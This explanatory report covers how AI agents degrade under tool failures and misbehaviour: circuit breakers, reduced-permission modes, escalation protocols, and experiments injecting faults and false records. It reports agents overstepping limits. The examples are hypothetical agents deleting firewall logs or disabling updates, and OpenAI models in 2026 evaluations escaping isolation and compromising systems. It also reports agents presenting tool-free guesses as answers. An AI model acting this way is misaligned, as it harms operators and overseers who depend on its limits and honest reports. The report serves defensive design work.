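# Circuit breakers, safe-mode tool sets and escalation protocols for AI agents

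## What does it mean for an AI agent to degrade rather than fail?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. An agent that handles customer refunds, for example, might look up an order, compare it with the refund policy, issue the payment and write to the customer. The result of each step goes back into the model before the next. Halfway through, the payment service may stop answering, or the agent may start refunding orders that nobody asked it to handle. The operator can then stop the agent outright or move it to a reduced mode, in which it still checks orders and drafts letters but can no longer issue payments. Engineers call the second option graceful degradation, and a degradation pattern is a rule that the operator sets in advance to bring it about.

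### The model, the harness and the tools

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop and lets it use tools, which are functions for reading from other systems or acting on them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The harness gives the model its information and executes or blocks each tool call the model generates.

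Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the word "harness" has no settled definition. They divide the harness into eight components, two of which matter most here. The permission model sorts actions into those that run automatically, those that need a person's approval and those that are forbidden. In their example of a web-research agent, searching and reading are automatic, while signing in or submitting a form needs the user's approval. The runtime handles checkpoints, retries and timeouts. The harness can also affect how well a model performs. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% on a set of 50 coding tasks in one harness and 12% in another.

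de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, adds a condition that matters a great deal for degradation: a harness must include at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. A line in the prompt that forbids refunds above $500 is an instruction, and the model may or may not follow it. Code that rejects every refund above $500 is a control. The same goes for a reduced mode. If it exists only as a sentence in the prompt, it lasts as long as the model complies.

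Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that gives agents and tools a common message format. Its July 2026 specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also states that a human should always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" is a strong recommendation, not a requirement, and the protocol does not prescribe how the person and the agent interact. So whoever builds the harness largely decides what happens after a call is denied or fails.

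### Why an agent is hard to restart

An ordinary web service handles each request independently. If one server crashes, another takes the next request, and the user at worst has to reload the page. MCP has moved towards this design. Its July 2026 revision introduced what the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls a stateless core, so tool servers no longer need to share a record of each session and a simple load balancer can spread requests among them.

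Unlike those servers, the agent that calls them depends at step 60 on what it gathered in steps 1 to 59. Anthropic's engineers found that errors compound over a long run, and that restarting from the beginning is expensive and frustrates users. They built their research system to resume from the point of the error instead, with regular checkpoints and automatic retries. They also tell the agent when a tool is failing so that it can adapt. They report that this "works surprisingly well" but give no figures.

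Losing context is more than a nuisance when an agent can change things as well as read them. If the refund agent crashes after 40 refunds out of 100 and restarts from the beginning, it pays 40 customers twice unless the payment tool can recognise a repeated request. Engineers call a tool idempotent if sending the same request again has no further effect. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends that every tool with side effects accept a token that identifies repeats. For work that spans several services, it also recommends that designers prepare compensating actions, which are steps that offset an earlier change.

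Refund number 41 is an in-flight action, because the agent had sent it but the bank had not yet confirmed it. An opinion piece in Gulf News explains that stopping the agent may not cancel a payment instruction like this one, and that the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Stopping the agent also does not correct the customer records it has already changed.

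### Degrading, tolerating, retrying, stopping

The idea of graceful degradation comes from the engineering of machines and computer services. A standard account is Amazon Web Services' *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, which recommends that a component keep performing its core function when a dependency becomes unavailable, even if that means serving stale data, substitute data or none. For example, an online shop's front page still shows products when its recommendation service is down. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* applies the idea to overload, when a system accepts lower performance or accuracy until the load falls, then resumes full function.

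Fault tolerance is more ambitious than degradation. If the refund agent's payment service fails and a duplicate takes over without anyone noticing, the system has tolerated the fault and nothing has degraded. Retrying is more modest, since the harness just sends the failed call again in case the trouble was brief, which it often is. But AWS warns that when a service is failing under load, repeated calls add to the load and make recovery harder. A kill switch stops the agent or the model entirely and leaves no reduced mode. Some lawmakers want such switches, but they don't make the other measures unnecessary. If one stops the refund agent at refund 41, that refund and the 59 after it still need handling.

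Degradation carries its own risks. The AWS document that recommends graceful degradation also advises engineers to make the path a system takes after a failure much simpler than the normal one, to test it, and generally to avoid fallbacks, meaning substitutes for the preferred tool or procedure. This caution makes sense because few people have ever seen how a path that runs only in emergencies behaves. Fallbacks are a greater concern for agents, because a substitute tool that behaves slightly differently changes what the model reads and therefore what it does next.

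### When the tool breaks and when the agent misbehaves

A dependency failure is a failure of something the agent relies on, such as a tool, a network or the service that runs the model. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) divides tool failures into timing failures, in which the result comes late or never, and content failures, in which a result arrives but is wrong or unusable. Either can be permanent (it recurs until somebody fixes the cause), transient (it passes by itself) or intermittent (it comes and goes in bursts). A well-formed but false answer is harder to detect than a timeout or an error message, because a wrong account balance in the right format looks like any other balance.

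A behavioural failure is one in which the agent's own actions go outside its permitted task or limits. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives examples in which every tool works correctly. An agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they cause reboots. Another agent, which installs software patches, is asked to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

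Those cases are hypothetical, but OpenAI reports a real one. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of other organisations' systems. Gertler and colleagues, who recount the incident, note that these evaluations ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's deployed products. They also cite a preliminary OpenAI result from a test it devised afterwards, in which the measured tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from a single evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues caution against treating it as a general multiplier. Still, it suggests that the harness can affect how an agent behaves as well as how it copes with broken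 tools.

The distinction between a failing dependency and a misbehaving agent matters because the two produce different signals and leave the operator able to rely on different things. A mechanism that counts error messages will detect a dead payment service but miss an agent that issues 200 unauthorised refunds, because each refund succeeds. Telling the agent about the problem, as Anthropic does with failing tools, works when the agent is still trying to do its job but makes little sense when the agent's conduct is the problem. Evidence about one kind of failure therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the other. For instance, Iannillo and colleagues exclude both attackers and faults inside the model, so their experiments cover only dependency failures.

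In practice, one kind of failure can turn into the other, so an operator who correctly classes a fault as an outage may soon have to reclassify it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a chain in which overloaded agents partially fail, fill the gaps with invented output, and pass it to other agents that accept it as true. One of them then selects a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

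### Keeping work going and keeping harm in

A degradation pattern should keep safe work going (continuity) and prevent unsafe action (containment). The six agencies want both. In one short list of secure defaults, they recommend that agents stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain situations, and that agents maintain partial functionality when some functions fail. Each recommendation is sensible by itself, but the list gives no order of priority between them.

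Often there is no conflict. If the payment service is down, blocking payments does no further harm, and the refund agent can keep drafting letters. A conflict arises when the fault casts doubt on the action that would reduce the harm.

In Nowaczyk's running example, an agent monitors the electric power systems of a fleet of autonomous service vehicles, and one vehicle reports that it is overheating. The agent fetches thermal data and runs a simulation. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a supervising component orders the vehicle to run at reduced power, which is reversible, and raises a priority ticket. If any check fails, perhaps because data are missing, the supervising component halts. It sends no command to the vehicle, gives a brief explanation and escalates to a human immediately.

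Now suppose the simulator has failed. The failure is fully contained, since the agent has done nothing to the vehicle without the simulator. But the vehicle is still hot, and it stays at full power until a person reads the message and acts. Reducing the power without a simulation might protect the battery, but the agent would be acting on an unchecked guess about a vehicle that may be in the middle of a job. Nowaczyk elsewhere lists reduced power among the conservative defaults that a supervisor could enforce after a failed check, so a designer who follows him could configure either response.

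The designer needs to know the system's safe state, the condition in which it can remain without causing further harm. Doing nothing is close to a safe state for the refund agent, at least for a day, but not for the overheating vehicle. "Stop when uncertain" is good advice only where stopping is safe, which nobody can determine without knowing what the agent is connected to. AWS treats a similar choice as much as a business discussion as a technical one. When a system cannot be both available and consistent, payment processing might keep its records consistent, while a real-time application might stay available.

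### The three patterns, and two words with double meanings

A circuit breaker monitors a component, such as a tool or a whole agent, and blocks its use once failures or other warning signs cross a threshold. After a pause, it can let a few trial calls through, and it restores normal use if they succeed.

A safe-mode tool subset is the set of tools and permissions that remain available to an agent in a reduced state. It might include only read-only tools. Nowaczyk similarly suggests that an agent with unreliable tools "degrade to read-only advice", and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically limiting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

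An escalation protocol specifies when an agent passes a decision to a person, which person it goes to, and what information goes with it. It must also specify what happens while the agent waits, because the person may take an hour to answer or may not answer at all.

The name "circuit breaker" comes from the electrical switch, and AI researchers have used it for two different things. In 2024 Andy Zou and colleagues used it for a training method that alters a model's internal representations to interrupt the processing that leads to harmful output. In this report, a circuit breaker sits in the harness, or between the harness and a tool, and cuts off the use of a component without changing the model. An agent could have either or both.

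"Escalation" is more confusing, because security specialists use the word for an attacker or an agent gaining privileges it should not have. The six agencies use both senses in the same document, where they want agents to escalate issues to human reviewers and warn of agents that escalate other agents' privileges. In this report, it always means passing a decision to a person.

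## How do agents behave when their tools fail?

Iannillo and colleagues tested this by making tool calls fail on purpose. Their program, MCP-Injector, intercepts every call between an agent and its tools, and can either pass the call through unchanged or inject a fault. Neither the agent nor the tools need any changes, so it works with any agent that uses MCP.

### Where the faults came from

To get a realistic mix of faults, the researchers collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers in September 2025 and took up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the threads by type and duration of failure, and two senior researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand as a check. About three quarters of the threads did not describe a failure. After also discarding unclear cases, the researchers had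 13,824 failure reports, which they divided into six types of fault.

| Fault | What MCP-Injector does | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message in place of the result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with wrong values | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never answers | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number in place of text | 4.0% |
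| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before answering | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes single characters in a few words | 1.4% |

Each fault is also permanent, transient or intermittent, and a permanent one lasts for the rest of the run. MCP-Injector picks each combination as often as it appears in the reports. For example, 9,075 of the 13,824 reports describe permanent explicit errors, so it picks those 65.6% of the time. Overall, 91.3% of the reports describe permanent faults, 8.0% intermittent ones and 0.75% transient ones.

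These percentages reflect what people report, not how often tools fail in operation. Few people file a bug report when a payment service fails for two seconds. Iannillo and colleagues recognise this and call their mix of faults a stress profile.

They then ran agents on 25 tasks, such as map, weather and unit conversion tasks, each with its own tool server. They used the 20-billion-parameter (20B) and 120-billion-parameter (120B) versions of gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download. Each model ran in three ready-made agent frameworks: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the framework that comes with the MCP-Bench benchmark. Each combination ran without MCP-Injector, with MCP-Injector passing everything through, and with MCP-Injector injecting faults. They ran each task three times under each condition, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored the finished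 runs out of 10, and unfinished runs scored zero.

Each fault applied to all the agent's tools, and most faulted runs hit a permanent fault on the first call. Switching to another tool therefore usually didn't help. This is more like losing a whole server than losing one tool, and no agent could have completed some of the tasks properly.

### Most runs finished, with much worse answers

Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, a drop of 60%, though the agents still finished more than 90% of runs. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%, so unfinished runs explain little of the drop. An operator who only checks whether runs finish would therefore miss most of it. The most common outcome, in 56% of faulted runs, was what the researchers call partial degradation, in which the agent usually finishes but does the task much worse.

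Under faults, the larger model did no better than the smaller one. The 120B model finished 91.1% of its runs and the 20B model finished 95.6%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 9.3, so it could be chance. About half of the gap was present without any faults. There was also no detectable difference in how much of its own fault-free score each model kept, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", overstates this evidence, which comes from only two models in one family and doesn't rule out a benefit from size.

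The choice of framework may matter more. LangChain agents finished 95% to 97% of their faulted runs, while agents in OpenAI's framework finished 88% to 95%. LangChain's error handling may explain the difference, but the frameworks also differ in how many calls they make and so in how many faults their agents meet. MCP-Bench agents met 8.6 faults per run on average, LangChain agents 2.3 and OpenAI agents 1.8. The number of faults can't fully explain the completion rates, since the OpenAI agents met the fewest faults and finished least often. Iannillo and colleagues call the framework effect suggestive, which seems right.

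The size of the drop also depended on the task. Scores fell by 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do from memory, but by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games.

### Retrying a fault that will not go away

Across 1,302 failed calls, the agents switched to a different tool 57% of the time, stopped calling tools and wrote an answer 22% of the time, and retried the same tool 21% of the time. These averages mostly reflect the MCP-Bench framework because it makes by far the most calls.

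The 120B model's written reasoning helps explain the retries. Typically the model guesses that it got a parameter or format wrong, then makes a slightly different call. In one run, after all three tools for valuing cars had denied access, the model wrote, "Since previous attempts denied access, maybe still can try?" and kept trying until it ran out of turns. In the reasoning that the researchers examined, the model never worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary.

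Repeatedly calling a failing tool can get expensive. In 38 of the 450 faulted runs, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one run it called it 12 times in a row. The most expensive of these runs made 52 tool calls and used 107,849 tokens, the small chunks of text that providers usually charge for.

The experiment gave retries almost no chance of working, though, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector delivered were transient or intermittent. With brief outages, the same habit would look sensible. A first retry is often reasonable, because a tool that is down for a second can return the same error as one that is down for a week, but a twelfth is harder to defend. All three frameworks let the model decide whether to retry a tool, and none cut the tool off after repeated failures, as a circuit breaker would.

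### High scores without evidence

Some agents scored well on task fulfillment without using their tools. In one unit-conversion run, the 120B model did every conversion from memory. It scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for using tools appropriately. The judge scores these separately, so a plausible answer can earn nearly full marks for the task without any tool output to support it.

Iannillo and colleagues call this tool bypass. They count a run as a bypass if it scores at least 4 for fulfilling the task and below 2 for using tools appropriately. The researchers conclude that faults are not the main cause of bypasses. They found 27 among the 450 faulted runs, but also 21 when MCP-Injector passed every call through and 16 when it was absent. In 17 of the 27 faulted cases, the agent never called a tool, so no fault could have reached it. Only the agents in OpenAI's framework bypassed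 their tools more often under faults, in 9 runs instead of 3, and that increase could be chance.

The habit matters more under faults. Runs that scored below 2 for tool use earned 5% of the credit for fulfilling tasks when the tools worked. Their share rose to 16% when the tools were faulty, because the agents that relied on them did badly.

The scoring can also penalise good behaviour. One agent told the user that it couldn't reach the map search and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on everything. Another agent couldn't reach its database of academic conferences, answered from memory, and scored 9.4 for the task and 9.8 for its use of tools. The operator of a refund agent would want it to say when it can't look up an order, even if it could make a convincing guess. The 60% drop is a poor measure of how safely these agents failed, because the score gives little or no credit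 for admitting that a tool is broken.

### Brief outages and false records

Because almost all of those faults were permanent, the study can't show how agents handle temporary ones. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) offers some evidence. The task was to work out which country's value-added tax applies to a sale, at what rate, and who has to pay it. Santos tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 40 synthetic cases with known answers. In one set-up, a single agent did the whole job. In four others, a coordinating program gave the work to one, two, three or five workers, each a separate call to the model with its own instructions. The fault tests came to 3,000 runs, which used the real model and faults that Santos injected.

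In one test, Santos made a model call time out. In another, the tool that looks up tax rates failed once and then recovered. The harness allowed up to three repair attempts, and accuracy did not measurably fall in any set-up. The tax-rate outage affected only 8 of the 40 cases, so a small effect might not show up in the average. Still, in every set-up at least 39 of the 40 affected runs produced a result that passed the automatic checks.

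With one worker, a timeout raised accuracy from 72% to 88%. The worker redid the whole job about two more times, and the checks filtered the new attempts. This used nearly three times as many tokens. Santos presents this as a descriptive finding from a small pilot.

Retrying helps only if the agent still has the task in its context. In the first version of the timeout test, a bug made each repair attempt start from an empty conversation, and every run failed. Santos fixed the bug and reran the test.

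False information did far more damage. Santos replaced one intermediate record, such as the decision about which country's tax applies, with a false one in the correct format. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 56% for the single agent, and from 83% to 34.5% for both the two-worker and three-worker set-ups. The automatic checks missed most of the bad results because they test only format and internal consistency, not whether a record is true.

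Dividing the work made the results worse because each worker treated the records it received as facts. The coordinated set-ups later replaced the false record in about 78% of cases, but often only after other workers had used it, and sometimes the replacement was also wrong. The single agent did better partly because Santos inserted the false record after that agent had already written the rest of its answer. The comparison among the coordinated set-ups is fairer. The set-up with one worker lost 31.5 percentage points, and those with two or more lost between 46 and 48.5.

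### Rerouting without asking the model

If models are poor at recognising a failed tool, ordinary software could handle the failure for them. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) proposes a router that treats the tools as a network and gives each connection a weight. The router uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, to find the sequence of tools with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, the router sets the weights of that tool's connections to infinity and runs the algorithm again.

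Suppose a refund agent normally pays through Stripe and confirms by email. If both fail, the router finds the next cheapest route, which pays through Razorpay, another payment company, and confirms by text message. The router calls the model only if no route is left, and the model then has to choose a lesser goal.

Bholani compared the router on 19 scenarios with ReAct, a common design in which the model reasons before every action, and with a fixed workflow that had a hand-written fallback for each single failure. The router and ReAct handled all 19 correctly, but ReAct needed 123 model calls and the router needed 9. The workflow handled 16 correctly. In the other three, several tools were down at once, and the workflow skipped a step without reporting it. In one of these, the customer got the refund but was not told about it.

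Bholani ran all of these tests in simulation, with mock tools and a scripted stand-in for the model. They show that the routing logic works as designed, but provide little evidence of how a real agent would perform. The scenarios include tools that are down, but none that return false data. Somebody also has to build the network by hand for each domain. The paper proposes a circuit breaker for each tool, but Bholani did not test it.

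Rerouting a refund from Stripe to Razorpay can also pay the customer twice. The router counts a timeout as a failure, but Stripe may have accepted the refund before the connection timed out. A token that identifies repeated requests would not prevent this, because Razorpay has no record of what Stripe received. Rerouting is much safer for a lookup than for an action that may still be in progress.

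Prakash (2026) applies a similar idea to messages in LDP, a protocol for agents that delegate work to one another. Two agents start with the most compact message format they both support. If it fails, they drop to the next simpler one, ending with plain text. In 40 simulated communication failures, agents using this fallback chain completed every task, against 35% in the comparison condition. Every agent must support plain text, so the perfect score largely follows from the protocol's design, as Prakash acknowledges. The test also covered failed message formats, not broken tools, so it adds little evidence about how an agent copes when a tool such as a payment service is unavailable.

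None of these four papers tests a frontier model from 2026. Iannillo and colleagues ran both their models on a single desktop computer, and Santos used a cheaper model from 2025. A stronger model might recognise sooner that a tool has failed, or it might just write a more convincing answer without it. Iannillo and colleagues say the closest work to their own is Aayush Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under timeouts, rate limits and changes in data format.

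## How does a circuit breaker work around an agent?

In the agent frameworks that Iannillo and colleagues tested, a model can keep calling a failing tool until the run reaches its limit of 40 rounds, 40 turns or 25 steps, depending on the framework. With a circuit breaker, ordinary code determines when the calls stop.

The idea is older than AI agents. Michael Nygard popularised it among software engineers in his 2007 book *Release It!*, but Marc Brooker notes in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022) that it may not have originated there.

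### Closed, open and half-open

The names of a breaker's states come from electrical circuits, where current flows through a closed circuit and stops at an open one. A closed breaker therefore lets calls through. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, gives code for the standard version, which works as follows:

1. The breaker starts closed. It passes every call to the tool and counts the failures.
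2. When the failures reach a threshold, the breaker opens (or trips) and starts a timer.
3. While open, it answers every call with an immediate error and does not contact the tool.
4. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through.
5. If the trial call succeeds, the breaker closes and sets its count back to zero. If the call fails, the breaker opens again and restarts the timer.

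The timer gives the system time to fix whatever went wrong, as Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains. Blocking the calls also reduces the load on a failing tool.

Fowler's code trips after five timeouts in a row, because any success resets the count. He also suggests tripping at a failure rate, such as 50%, or setting different limits for different errors, such as 10 timeouts but only three connection failures. Some errors shouldn't count at all. If the refund agent looks up a customer who doesn't exist, "not found" is the right answer. Excluding these errors is more important with agents, because a model can get a parameter wrong, and a tool that rejects the request is working properly.

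AWS recommends the same mechanism for agents under the name "automatic cutoff" and calls its states normal, blocked and probing. The example settings in AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* block a tool when 50% of calls fail within 60 seconds or when five calls in a row time out. The breaker tries the tool again after 30 seconds. AWS advises putting a cutoff on every external dependency, including those that have never caused an incident. It calls cutoffs "the single most effective control" for preventing cascading failures, but gives no measurements.

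### An outage with and without a breaker

Suppose the refund agent needs the order database at each of six steps, and the database has stopped responding. The agent waits 30 seconds for each call and makes four attempts at each step before moving on. It makes 24 calls over 12 minutes and gets no data.

With AWS's five-timeout rule, the breaker opens after the first attempt at the second step, 2.5 minutes into the outage. The other 19 calls fail immediately. If the agent is still working 30 seconds later, one of its calls becomes the trial call and may hang for another 30 seconds. Bholani proposes a background check that contacts each tool every 5 to 30 seconds, so that no customer's request has to serve as the test.

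The breaker saves waiting time, but not necessarily model calls. Each immediate error still goes back to the model, which may keep adjusting its request until it has used up most of its 25 or 40 turns on a blocked tool. The error message should therefore make clear that the tool is unavailable and when it might return. The harness can also stop offering the tool until the breaker closes.

When the breaker blocks a tool, the agent still needs something else to do. Fowler's example is a credit card authorisation that goes into a queue until the service recovers. AWS recommends a chain of fallbacks for each critical tool: another tool, then a reduced mode, then a person. It keeps the order in a central list of tools instead of in each agent's code. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* adds that users should know when they are getting a lower-quality answer.

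### False trips

A healthy tool also fails sometimes. Suppose a tool fails 10% of the time, each failure is independent of the others, and the breaker trips when at least half of the calls it has counted failed. The chance of at least *k* failures in *n* calls is

P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n−i), added up from i = k to i = n.

This gives a 0.81% chance of exactly three failures in five calls and a 0.05% chance of four or five, so the chance of three or more is about 0.86%. The table compares this with longer counts and with a faulty tool that fails 60% of the time.

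| Calls counted | Failures needed to trip | Chance that the healthy tool trips the breaker | Chance that the failing tool trips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 68% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.16% | 83% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0007% | 87% |

The chance of a false trip is about 7 in a million with 20 calls and about 0.9% with five, which is more than 1,000 times as high. If 1,000 sessions each make five calls and each has its own breaker, eight or nine of them will lose a working tool. Counting only five calls is also worse at detecting a tool that is really failing. Real errors tend to come in bursts, which makes false trips more likely than calculated here. AWS's example of 50% errors in 60 seconds doesn't include a minimum number of calls, so taken literally, it would trip the breaker after a single failed call in a quiet minute.

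This affects agents more than most software because one session may call a given tool only a few times. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiments, agents in two of the three frameworks encountered about two faults per run on average. A breaker that required five timeouts and reset its count with each run would hardly ever have opened for those agents.

In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) simulated 100 clients, each with its own breaker that blocked only retries. The breakers started to trip at around half the failure rate he expected. When he divided the same number of requests among 1,000 clients, the breakers tripped too early so often that the clients behaved almost as if they never retried. Brooker says sharing information between clients would change the results, but would make the system much more complex because the clients would have to find and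 communicate with each other.

AWS's solution keeps each breaker's state in a fast data store that every agent can read. If five sessions call the dead order database at the same moment, a shared breaker can open after 30 seconds, and every later session avoids the wait. But a false trip takes the tool away from every agent, and one agent that sends malformed requests could cause a false trip if the breaker counts those errors. The data store is also a new dependency, so the harness needs a rule for what to do when it can't read the store.

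### When only part of a service is down

Brooker, who works at AWS, makes the more basic objection that circuit breakers "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures". His example is a database split into three parts by customer name. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the part that holds A to H, while the other two work normally. If the breaker trips, customers in the other two parts lose a service that was working for them, but if it doesn't trip, it serves no purpose. The breaker would need to predict whether a particular call will succeed, and a caller usually knows too little about the service's internals to do that.

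The usual solution is to make breakers narrower. *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) draws on experience at DoorDash, a food delivery company whose platform has more than 500 services. In one simplified example, a single breaker covers creating, changing and cancelling payments. A bug that affects only cancellations trips the breaker, so customers can no longer place orders. With a separate breaker for each operation, they would lose only the ability to cancel.

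Even one breaker per operation can be too broad. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe an outage at Audible, the audiobook company, that began when the metadata for a popular audiobook was missing. The app retried, then the listeners retried, until the servers ran out of capacity. A useful breaker would have blocked requests for that one book, whereas a breaker on all audiobook requests would have caused an outage of its own. Narrow breakers also take more work, because many existing libraries require developers to write a separate function for each operation instead of reusing code as they normally would.

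How well a circuit breaker works around an agent depends largely on how broad the agent's tools are. A tool that only issues refunds is already fairly narrow, but one that runs any database query or any command on a computer puts hundreds of operations behind one name, so a breaker on it has the problem Brooker describes.

Narrow breakers also bring back the problem of false trips. If four breakers split 20 calls evenly, each counts only five. A sensible compromise is to give each operation its own breaker but share it among all sessions, so that its scope stays narrow and it still counts plenty of calls.

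Another option is to block only retries, which Brooker calls "a nice approach". First attempts always go through, so Jane and Tracy still get served. In the outage above, the refund agent would make four calls at the first step and one at each of the other five. Those nine calls would take 4.5 minutes, which is slower than with a full breaker but much faster than 12 minutes. However, the harness would have to recognise retries, which isn't easy when the model changes the request slightly each time.

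Brooker prefers a token bucket, a counter that limits retries and is unrelated to a model's tokens. Each successful call adds a fraction of a token, such as a tenth, and each retry uses one token. Retries therefore decline gradually as failures increase, whereas a breaker switches them on and off. With many small clients, the bucket allows too many retries because each client starts with a full bucket and empties it too slowly.

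### Cutting off the model itself

An agent can still do other things when a breaker blocks one tool, but it can't decide anything when the breaker blocks the model endpoint, the service that runs the model. Every other agent that shares the endpoint also stops, unless ordinary code or another model can take over.

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes running 11 Claude Code agents at once on the same Anthropic account key. Three failed with connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had been spaced five seconds apart.

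HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the endpoint. It retries failed requests for them, limits how many run at once, and halves that limit after an error. Its circuit breaker opens when at least half of the requests in a window of 20 fail. The breaker then rejects every request for 10 seconds, with a message about when to retry, before letting one through as a test.

The researchers tested HiveMind on a simulation of the incident, with mock agents and a mock endpoint. With all of HiveMind's features on, every agent survived. Seven of the 11 died when the researchers removed retries, but only one died when they removed the breaker and the adjustable limit together.

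That one death is weak evidence that the breaker helps. In the main experiment, HiveMind lost two of the 11 agents in the same scenario with everything switched on, so a difference of one could easily be chance. The mock endpoint also produced random errors on only 13% of requests, far below the breaker's 50% threshold, so the breaker may rarely have opened. The test does show that coordinating retries helps. If 10 agents independently retry after hitting a rate limit, their requests can arrive together and exceed it again.

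Switching to another provider can cause the same problem. *ContinuityBench* (2026) reports a retry storm when many sessions moved to a fallback provider with a limited request quota. The standard remedy is for each session to wait longer after each failure, plus a random amount of time so that the sessions don't all retry at once. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running agents on small models, keeps a separate breaker for each provider, so one failing provider doesn't disable the others. It also never retries authentication failures, invalid requests or model refusals, since repeating those is unlikely to help.

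### Tripping on what the agent does

To catch an agent that misbehaves through successful calls, a breaker has to count something other than errors.

Token use is the easiest thing to measure. HiveMind gives each agent a token budget, warns it at 85%, and at 100% saves its state and stops it. A budget like this stops a runaway loop whatever the cause, but token use is a poor guide to harm, because deleting a firewall log takes very few tokens. A limit on dollars refunded per hour would suit the refund agent better, but the agent could still make 200 unauthorised $5 refunds without reaching a $2,000 limit.

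A breaker can also trip on repeated actions. One of Iannillo and colleagues' agents, for example, called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. Deciding what counts as a repeat is difficult. A rule against identical calls would miss many loops, since the model usually changed something between attempts. A rule against many calls to the same tool would stop the refund agent halfway through a legitimate list of 100 refunds. Neither rule would catch an agent that does its damage in a single call.

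An attempt to do something outside the agent's permitted scope is stronger evidence of trouble. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, which determines the services it can call and the data it can read. A permission check blocks each call outside that role, and a breaker can also count the blocked attempts and cut the agent off after one or several. The threshold can be much lower than for tool errors, because a well-behaved agent should rarely try to leave its role, though a confused one might pick the wrong tool. But a permission check can't detect the misuse of a permitted tool, as when the patching agent deleted firewall logs it had permission to delete.

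An operator who watches for several signals must also decide which takes priority. Bholani's router gives each warning a priority score and acts on the highest. In one of Bholani's examples, a request for a $15,000 refund arrives while the payment service is down. The refund's risk warning scores 0.95 and would normally trigger escalation, but the outage scores 0.99, so the router looks for another way to pay. A safer design would keep the risk warning active, because a refund that size needs checking whichever company processes it.

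The remaining signal, falling answer quality, is the hardest to measure because something has to judge the answers.

### Agents that get worse without failing

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a breaker for agents that still respond promptly and in the right format but give worse answers. In the main test, three agents had one skill and three had another, and every task needed both. The tasks were reasoning, maths and academic questions with known answers. Healthy agents used the 120B version of gpt-oss for tasks within their skill. To degrade two agents, the researchers replaced that model with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters and left everything else the same.

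Before anyone uses an agent's output, a healthy neighbour with the same skill scores it three times from 0 to 1, and MeshHeal takes the middle score. If it is 0.4 or lower, or the three scores disagree widely, two reviewers score the output, discuss it and score it again. If their average score is still too low, they write replacements, which another review step combines into one. This gives the current task some protection before there is enough evidence to trip the breaker. In one audit, the replacements corrected 15 of 32 wrong answers and made one of 32 right answers wrong.

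The breaker compares each agent's scores with those of healthy neighbours doing the same kind of work. It averages the agent's last eight shortfalls, subtracts the typical shortfall among healthy agents, and divides by the normal variation in healthy agents' shortfalls. A result of 1.2 or more puts the agent on watch. It keeps working, but two reviewers check everything it produces. Two consecutive results of 2 or more isolate the agent, which then receives no ordinary work. After every 10 tasks it becomes eligible for a trial task, much like the trial call of a half-open breaker.

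In a test where two agents got worse and recovered at different times, the circuit breaker took an average of 8 tasks to isolate one and 12 to isolate the other, with a range of 2 to 22 across five repetitions. Apart from the trials, both agents stayed isolated until they recovered. After that, they needed about 45 more tasks to return to normal work, partly because the trials are infrequent.

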